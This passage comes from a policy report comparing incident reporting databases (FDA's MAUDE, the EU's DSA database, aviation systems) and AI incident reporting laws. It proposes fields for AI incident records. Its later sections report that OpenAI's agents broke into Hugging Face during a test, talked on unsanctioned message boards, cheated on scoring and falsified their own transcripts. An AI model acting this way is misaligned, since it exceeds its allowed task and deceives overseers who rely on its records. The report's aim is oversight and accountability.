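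After the KFF Health News investigation in March 2019, FDA ended the programme and released 5.7 million records. KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research* describes how outsiders used them. The consulting firm Pharm3r calculated that the hidden records made up about 40% of all device reports from the previous two decades, and that 44% of the devices in them were implants, compared with 10% in MAUDE. ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals on safety, used the stapler records when it named stapler misuse the top technology hazard of the year. FDA tightened its oversight of staplers in 2021.

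The hidden records included 176 deaths, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. Two-thirds of the deaths involved certain heart valves, the only devices for which the programme allowed summary reports of deaths. Companies should have reported the other 60 or so individually. FDA says it usually told companies to file an individual report when it found such a case, so some of the 60 may also be in MAUDE.

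The released files still lacked important details. Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager who now analyses device data, pointed out that a record might list a "biocompatibility" problem with a breast implant without showing whether the patient had developed cancer or only needed a new implant. FDA published codes for patients' problems in February 2022, more than two years after the first release.

Summary reporting continued after the programme closed. FDA allows makers of more than 5,000 types of device to summarise malfunctions, as long as they file a public report with the number of events. A BMJ study has since found that the agency also continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public (Kenner 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*). In 57% of the reports the researchers examined, the company described an adverse event "without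 identified device or use problem". In 11%, the company wrongly recorded several events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events from anyone who added up the totals. The same vague phrase ranks third among all device problem codes in FDA's counts for June to October 2026, with 71,178 uses.

Many individual reports also arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022. The researchers compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date FDA received the report.

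| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release says companies failed to submit over 1.2 million reports on time, but that figure includes reports with missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were late by the companies' own dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could considerably reduce the total by dealing with a few companies. As with Tesla's late crash reports, the company itself supplies the date of notice, so the true delay may be longer.

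### What MAUDE contains about AI devices

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the reports on 823 devices that use artificial intelligence or machine learning. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. The researchers also measured how often four fields were empty or contained "No information".

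| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The paper gives 73% for the second field, but its counts (610 of 943) give 65%. The differences may have little to do with AI, because a few products dominate the sample. Someone who complains about a home glucose meter may never answer the company's follow-up questions, whatever software the meter uses. The location field is probably so often empty because it is in a part of the form meant for hospitals and importers, while manufacturers file most reports.

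Babic and colleagues also read the reports' narratives and found some that contradicted the menu entries. Both reports with the event type "Death" concerned users of the glucose meter. In one, the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other, nothing indicated that the device was involved. Under FDA's instructions, companies should use this category only if the device may have contributed to the death. An analyst who had only the menu entries would have counted two deaths linked to AI devices.

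In a less clear example, a hospital patient received a negative result from a heart analysis service, then had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury and later found that one of its analysts had made a mistake. The researchers consider the injury classification inaccurate because the software hadn't failed. But the FDA's rules treat user error as a possible factor in a reportable event, and patients depend on the people who operate the service as well as the software. Adding a separate field for human error would be more informative than removing the injury from the record.

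Some failures of AI devices can't be seen in any single report. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have the disease. No single estimate is clearly wrong, because one in five patients with an 80% estimate should be healthy. The fault shows only when someone compares all 100 estimates with the outcomes. The researchers suggest that manufacturers also report every quarter on changes to a device's training data and on the conditions in which people use it.

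Even finding the right reports takes a lot of work, because the standard list of device names has no code for AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes screening reports by hand after automated language analysis proved too inaccurate. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found reports by manufacturer and device name. The international problem codes it applied put conventional programs and AI systems in the same software category, so the code alone doesn't show whether a problem was an ordinary programming error or a bad prediction.

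### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a company that hosts users' content to explain its decision when it removes a post or restricts an account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), this "statement of reasons" must include the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, whether the company used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. Online platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

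*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyses all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. These statements cover only actions the platforms chose to take, so the database has no record of a dangerous post that a platform overlooked. It also doesn't reproduce the removed posts, so an outsider can't judge whether a particular removal was justified.

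The study looked for database entries that contradicted one another, then compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports on moderation. It found striking inconsistencies, most of all at X, formerly Twitter. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that X's inconsistencies particularly concerned automated moderation. If a platform's database entries attribute every decision to a person but its transparency report attributes most removals to software, an outsider can tell that at least one account is wrong, but not which.

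The form also contributed to the problems. *The DSA Transparency Database* found it partly inadequate for what platforms needed to report, and *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study, concluded that it left platforms a lot of discretion. Two platforms can follow the rules and still describe the same kind of removal differently, much as carmakers typed different things into NHTSA's version box.

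The transparency reports had a similar weakness, because many platforms didn't explain how they had compiled their statistics. In November 2024 the Commission adopted standard templates for these reports, and platforms had to collect data in the new format from July 2025. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), which tests Instagram's DSA data for consistency, cites the templates as the official rules. Common categories make it easier to compare platforms and to check a report against the database. However, entries can still be false, and figures from before and after the change may not be comparable.

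### Access for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers apply for data that the largest platforms and search engines don't publish. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and applications opened on 28 October. According to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, researchers must submit a detailed application to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health, and promise to publish their results free of charge. A journalist with no link to a research organisation can't qualify, although a separate provision gives a wider group access to data that is already public.

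The regulator in the platform's home country decides, and for many large platforms that country is Ireland. If it approves a request, the platform must supply the data through a software interface or a secure computing environment. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, adds that the rules cover documentation of the data's structure and a log of changes. These records would spare researchers much of the guesswork that analysts of the crash file have had to do.

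Under Article 40, a platform can object that a request would expose confidential information such as trade secrets, but it has to propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. Under NHTSA's Order, by contrast, the text stays hidden until the agency rules on the company's confidentiality claim.

Experience so far has been discouraging. One research team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and was refused about 80 working days later, on 19 February 2026. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the team's own account, says that the application failed on five of seven points. The regulator found that the researchers hadn't proved their status or shown enough about their independence and data security. Two of the researchers had taken part in a pilot project on these procedures, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the refusal. However,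 the application was one of the first, and later applicants can learn from it.

Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but none had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The official who gave these figures said the process was improving as guidance developed. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). The Irish regulator can end an approved researcher's access if the conditions are no longer met (Mondaq).

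### Aviation's confidential reports and public investigations

US aviation separates three kinds of information that the Order combines in one form: people's accounts of mistakes and hazards, recordings from ordinary flights, and evidence about accidents.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. NASA's analysts read the reports and can phone the reporter for more detail. They remove identifying details and publish many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA discovers the violation another way.

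Many airlines also collect flight recorder data from routine flights, which can show, for example, that crews often approach a certain runway too fast. They pool data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme so that the FAA and airlines can look for hazards no single airline would notice. Only participants can access the data, under agreed rules, and the public sees little more than summaries.

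Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of accidents immediately, and the board can then collect wreckage, recordings and testimony. It publishes much of the factual evidence along with its finding of the probable cause, so outsiders can check its reasoning, which is impossible for nearly all crash reports under the Order.

The collision of a passenger jet and an Army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows how this system can fail. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-02* (2026) criticises both the FAA and the Army for failing to share and analyse safety data proactively, and makes 50 recommendations. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA already had data on repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, but didn't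 analyse it sufficiently or act in time. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* article reports more than 15,200 air separation incidents, in which aircraft passed close to each other, since 2021.

The FAA had plenty of data but lacked analysis of it. It's uncertain whether outside analysts would have noticed the danger sooner, but they couldn't examine the restricted data. The public learned much more about the close encounters only after 67 people had died and the NTSB was investigating.

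Voluntary reporting had also partly failed. Legal protection from the regulator doesn't protect employees from their managers. According to the Washington Examiner, the board heard that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

### What depends on voluntary reporting

Aviation is a popular model for incident reporting, but some of its features depend on reporting being voluntary. NASA promises confidentiality and limited protection from punishment because a pilot who misread an instrument may be the only person who knows about the mistake. A company under a mandate is legally required to report. If NHTSA gave companies the same protection, it would lose the penalties it uses to enforce that requirement, such as the one Cruise paid.

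Removing identities also suits a voluntary system better than a mandatory one. A pilot's report of a confusing runway sign is useful whichever airline the pilot works for. But a recurring software fault is specific to a particular company and software version, so without those details an outsider couldn't find it or check whether an update had fixed it. Removing the company's name might not conceal its identity anyway, because few companies run driverless taxis and the city and car model would often identify the operator.

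Restrictions on pooled flight data have a similar origin. Airlines share their data on the understanding that the FAA won't publish it or normally use it for enforcement, and they could withdraw if it did. A regulator that can require data doesn't have to accept those terms. It may still restrict access for privacy or commercial reasons, but it can't justify the restriction by the need to keep companies in the programme.

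A pilot who doesn't report a mistake usually breaks no rule, so NASA can't audit its database for completeness. But a regulator can investigate and penalise a manufacturer that fails to report a death it knows about.

Other parts of the aviation system don't depend on volunteers. The NTSB investigates accidents whether or not the airline wants it to. A regulator's staff could also call a company about an unclear report, just as NASA's analysts call pilots. Mandatory and voluntary reporting can also coexist. MAUDE accepts reports from doctors and patients about the same devices that manufacturers must report on, which gives the public a second account of some events.

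### Openness, detail and reliability

The sources that are open to everyone and cover the most events are also the ones where companies write most of the entries and few people check them.

| Source | Who can see it | Detail | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | Anyone | Narratives, models and problem codes, but no exposure | Mostly unverified, with many late or incomplete reports |
| DSA database | Anyone | Reasons for each decision, but not the content | Platforms use the fields inconsistently |
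| DSA researcher access | Approved researchers | Platforms' internal data | Untested, as nobody had data by May 2026 |
| NASA's voluntary reports | Anyone, without identities | First-hand accounts of hazards | Analysts can question the reporter, but many events go unreported |
| Pooled flight data | Programme participants | Recordings of routine flights | Instruments record the data, but outsiders can't check the analysis |
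| NTSB investigations | Anyone | Evidence and probable cause | High, but for few events |

MAUDE is the closest of these to the crash file, and is much more open about individual events. Any damage its narratives have done to the device industry has not been obvious enough for FDA to stop publishing them, which weakens the argument that companies must be able to withhold whole descriptions. But an open database can mislead people more than a visibly redacted one. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for stapler failures in 2016 had almost no way to know that more than 99% of the reports were held elsewhere, whereas an analyst who opens a Tesla crash report can see that the narrative is missing.

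Outsiders found many of the errors in MAUDE and the DSA database by comparing two pieces of information from the same company. Babic and colleagues compared event types with narratives, the BMJ researchers compared the date of notice with the date of receipt, and the DSA audits compared database entries with transparency reports. None of these comparisons required access to a company's internal systems, but each required both pieces of information. For most of Tesla's Level 2 crashes, outsiders can compare dates only to the nearest month and can't compare the menu entries with a narrative.

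## What will AI incident reporting laws let outsiders see?

Outsiders will see few details of individual incidents under the new reporting laws for general-purpose AI systems. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for such systems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's mandate took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's start on 1 January 2027. The American and European laws all require reports to be sent to officials, and none sets up a public file of individual reports like the one NHTSA has.

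### Who must report, and when

California's law, SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

The EU has two reporting schemes. Article 73 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of these models can meet that duty. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, summarises the code and the state laws.

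| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services (for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police) | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | New York Department of Financial Services (for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority) | January 2027 |
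| Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority | Originally August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident with a general-purpose model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

SB 53 has a much higher threshold than the Order. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident":

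- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
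- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Deception is the only type of incident that AI developers may have to report to California when nobody has been harmed. If thieves copy a model's weights but haven't yet used them, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. By contrast, a robotaxi company has to report about $1,000 of damage to a fence.

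The laws also differ on how sure a company must be that an incident has happened before it has to report it. Under the Order, unverified information is enough to start the reporting deadline. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. New York's "reasonable belief" standard is closer to the Order's, and makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation.

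### California's secret reports and annual summaries

A California report needs to include only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the software version, the cause, or the date the developer discovered the incident. Without the discovery date, even an official with the full report might not be able to tell whether it arrived on time. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

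Outsiders won't see the incident reports, because they are exempt from the California Public Records Act, according to the codified section reproduced by Counsel Stack. The exemption also covers whistleblowers' reports and developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which large developers normally send every three months.

California's exemption allows more secrecy than Tesla has for its crash reports. The Washington Post could make NHTSA defend its redactions of those reports in court, field by field. California's exemption covers the whole incident report, whether or not each sentence is commercially sensitive, so even a journalist who asked for only the date and the developer's name could be refused.

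There is good reason to keep some technical details in these reports secret. An account of how a model got around its developer's monitoring could help someone else do the same, while a description of a car crash rarely carries such a risk. But this is not a reason to withhold the fact that a named company had an incident in March. In SB 53, the legislature found that reporting should inform "the government and the public". CalMatters notes that the law's transparency measures don't give the public full visibility.

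California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

The main source for outsiders will be an annual report from the Office of Emergency Services, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Starting in January 2027, the office must send this report to the legislature and the governor. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

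Suppose the office reviews six incidents in a year, and in four of them the same company's model hid its actions from monitoring after one software update. The annual report might list six incidents, four involving deception. If it didn't name the company or the version, a reader couldn't tell one recurring fault from four unrelated ones. The law also covers so few companies that even a general description might identify the company involved, which gives officials a reason to be vague.

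The totals will be as hard to interpret as crash counts without mileage, and a count of zero could mean that no incidents happened or that nobody reported them. According to METR, a large developer that fails to report faces a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, which by definition have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 gives outsiders some material to compare with known incidents. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. If a company redacts one of these documents, it must normally describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. This redaction rule doesn't apply to incident reports, though it would be an improvement on the stock redaction notice in NHTSA's file.

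The public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page on the law from California's emergency office (Cal OES). The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for future policy. Companies manage and disclose their risks, and government bodies check their claims. The guide acknowledges that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Under this design, the public depends on officials to notice patterns in the incidents, as air travellers depended on the Federal Aviation Administration to analyse its data on close encounters between aircraft near Washington.

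### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the amendments kept the 72-hour deadline. METR considers the law quite similar to SB 53 apart from that deadline and a more detailed framework, so outsiders shouldn't expect it to reveal much more.

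Illinois's SB 315 also has a 72-hour deadline, and from 2028 it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. This could give outsiders an independent account of a company's procedures, which neither SB 53 nor the Order provides. But the required audit covers the law's section on frameworks and transparency reports, not the section that requires incident reporting. An auditor could therefore approve a company's procedures without checking whether it had reported every incident.

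### Europe's fuller reports

Article 73 covers more ordinary failures than SB 53 does. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to a single patient from a faulty diagnostic system could be enough.

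The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a compliance guide, explains that the reporting deadline is counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident, and must not alter evidence in ways that could affect later evaluation.

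DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says industry has criticised many terms in the definition as vague. If two companies interpret "serious harm" differently, their incident counts won't be comparable. In September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance meant to clarify the terms (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The accompanying template sets out the minimum information a report should contain. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, the EU also wants to align its reporting with international projects such as the OECD's incident monitor.

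An online copy of *Article 73* of the EU AI Act gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Outsiders therefore can't use the number of Article 73 reports in 2026 to measure how often high-risk systems fail.

Article 73 of the AI Act doesn't create a public database of incident reports. The reports go to authorities in 27 countries, so an outsider looking for a fault in one product might have to ask many authorities for records. The Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets and, unlike the Digital Services Act, doesn't give vetted researchers access to data.

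For general-purpose models, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code, but Meta hasn't, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

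The code requires much more detailed reports than SB 53. Developers must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, identify any patterns found in monitoring, and explain what they have done or recommend doing in response. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also tell users and businesses that build on their models how to report incidents, which should help them hear about failures their own monitoring misses.

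An analyst would need these details to look for a systematic failure, but they go to the European AI Office. The Commission has also issued a template for the incident reports. According to METR's summary, the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That may encourage companies to be candid with officials, but it doesn't give outsiders access to the reports.

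### Incident data in the federal bills

Congress has not yet passed a reporting law for these models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. The SAFE AI Act would also mandate incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify who would see the reports.

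The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, lists nearly the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it would make theft of a model's weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, gives the deadline as 72 hours. A new under secretary of commerce would receive the reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). State attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports, whereas NHTSA says it can't share redacted crash information with states.

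A federal law could also reduce what Californians learn. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't send reports to California. If the office did so and developers chose to follow the federal rule, the state's annual summary could omit their incidents. New York's regulator can approve federal alternatives too, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

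### Public collections built from the news

Outsiders already have open collections of AI incidents. Editors compile the AI Incident Database, an archive of harms and near harms, largely from news stories, and the OECD's monitor collects news reports automatically. Both name the companies and systems involved when the press does, so readers can look for repeated failures by one product, which they won't be able to do with California's anonymised summaries.

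Like the lists of Tesla deaths, these collections depend on what journalists find newsworthy. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may get dozens of stories, while a model that disables a log inside a developer's own network gets none, because nobody outside the company knows about it. A rise in the number of entries may show only that newspapers have become more interested in AI.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents were its own. Until then, a database based on news reports could have recorded the attack but not who had developed the agents.

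The public found out about the attack partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, which no outside victim could have reported. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

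### What METR learned inside OpenAI

In late July OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the records they received:

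- More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on their main message board.
- About 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their unedited written reasoning.
- Answers from nine OpenAI researchers about the incident and how the company had assembled the data.

These records let METR investigate questions that a short incident report would leave open. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and looked for ways to cheat. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

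METR also found that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored. This corrected OpenAI's account, reported by The Decoder, that they broke in to steal solutions to the test. Hiding the solutions more carefully might therefore not prevent such break-ins, and a company would also need to look at why the agents tried to cheat on impossible tasks.

METR's findings improved with more data. For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, some of them duplicates, selected by searching for agents that used the message board. On that visit, METR learned that a term in the messages was an agent's name, not a phase of a project as it had thought. It also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts to check how much was missing. This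 is similar to comparing crash reports with police records, except that both sets of records came from OpenAI.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to conceal their cheating. The false entries METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Unlike a car, an AI system can try to deceive investigators by falsifying its own records, so an AI reporting scheme may need logs that the system can't change.

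OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. It chose the period, and nearly everything METR reviewed dated from 7 to 13 July, so the review missed the earlier message boards and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't judge OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the company's planned fixes. They had to request data rather than search for it themselves, and couldn't question the unreleased model that accounted for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was responsible for about 5%.

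The volume of data was another limit. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so METR gave much of the reading to AI agents, though it thought they were often unreliable. This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and METR took no payment. Few journalists or academics could do the same work without the developer's help.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator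 with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and the agreement didn't cover checking its claims.

### Would any law have required publication?

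None of these laws would have required OpenAI to publish what METR found. It isn't even clear that the incident was reportable.

Under SB 53, the break-in would count as a loss of control only if it had caused death or injury, and none of the published accounts describes any. The deception clause is a closer fit, because some agents falsified records of their work. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. But Greenblatt reports that the agents' deception only rarely seemed aimed at people, as its target was the automated scoring. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. OpenAI could reasonably have decided to file a report or not to, and the public-records exemption prevents outsiders from finding out from the state which it did.

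The reporting period would also have started late. Fortune reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and a developer can't report an incident it hasn't discovered. Even if the RAISE Act had been in force, its "reasonable belief" test would have helped only once OpenAI had some reason to suspect its own agents.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the incident may fall outside the EU's definition too. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, which the attack didn't damage. The Commission has recognised that the definition, written for AI systems, fits general-purpose models poorly. The incident would fit more naturally under the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models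 used only for research or development before release. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applied to the unreleased model behind most of the attack.

If the code did apply, the AI Office would receive a root-cause analysis from OpenAI, but the code would not require anyone to publish it or let a group like METR check it against the transcripts. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because it covers loss of control even when no one is injured, but the report would have gone to the Department of Commerce.

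## What should each AI incident record contain?

An incident record should contain enough detail for an analyst to recognise a recurring fault. Many crash reports lack that detail, and California requires AI incident reports but doesn't require them to include it. A better form would prevent most of these gaps. The format below has ten fields. Companies would file all of them with the regulator, even if the public saw only some.

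| Field | What the company enters | What it lets an analyst do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident identifier | One permanent number that every reporter uses | Count incidents instead of reports |
| Dates | When the incident began and ended, and when each company learned of it | Measure delays and match the incident with other records |
| Versions | The exact release of the model and of the product built on it | See whether a fault appears in one release and disappears after a fix |
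| Configuration and tools | The system's tools, permissions, memory and safeguards | Find failures that cluster around one tool or a missing safeguard |
| Conditions of use | The task and setting, and whether the developer intended that use | Compare failures that happened in similar conditions |
| Failure type | What the system did, in plain words and as a standard category | Group similar failures |
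| Harm or near harm | Who suffered what, or what prevented the harm | Rank incidents by severity and learn which safeguards work |
| Detection | Every way in which the incident came to light | Judge which kinds of incident a company probably misses |
| Confidence | "Known", "estimated", "disputed" or "unknown" for each entry | Check whether a finding depends on doubtful facts |
| Correction history | Every earlier entry, with who changed it, when and why | Spot late or misleading accounts |

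### One number for each incident

A shared incident number would prevent the double counting that is common in the crash data. The regulator could issue it when the first company reports, and that company could pass it on to the others involved. When two companies report before either knows about the other, the regulator can keep both numbers and mark one as an alias, so that old references still work.

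*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of failures and security weaknesses involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Each record has a permanent number that is never reassigned. The researchers collected 602 candidates from public sources and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. They publish each merging decision so that others can check the count.

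It is hard to decide where one incident ends and another begins. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats this as unresolved, both for failures that recur and for harm spread across many deployments of one model. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent delete files at 300 businesses. Counting this as one incident hides the scale, but counting it as 300 makes one mistake look like hundreds. The regulator could give each business's loss its own ID and add a group ID for the shared cause, so that analysts can count losses or causes. Kumar and colleagues instead give a whole campaign one record, however many victims it has. That is simpler, but a single lost file then counts as much as a mass deletion.

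### Which system failed, and what it could do

A regulator could avoid the inconsistent version names in the crash reports by making developers register each release and letting reporters choose only from that list. An AI incident record needs to identify both the model version and the product version, because a business that deploys a model can change its own product while the model stays the same, for example by rewriting the model's standing instructions or connecting it to a new database.

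The configuration matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do serious damage if it has the password to a company's database. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which proposes a format for coding incidents for insurance, lists the prompt, model, memory, tools and identity as separate layers of a system. The format also has separate columns for the evidence available and the evidence an insurance claim would need.

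Public sources rarely contain these details. Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish what tool access the agent had in any of their 487 records, or how the safeguards had performed in 390 of them. They mark such gaps as unknown, because a news story that doesn't mention a safeguard is no evidence that there wasn't one. Only the developer and the deployer (the business that uses the system) are likely to have this information, so a mandate has to require them to report it.

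### Harm, near harm and how incidents come to light

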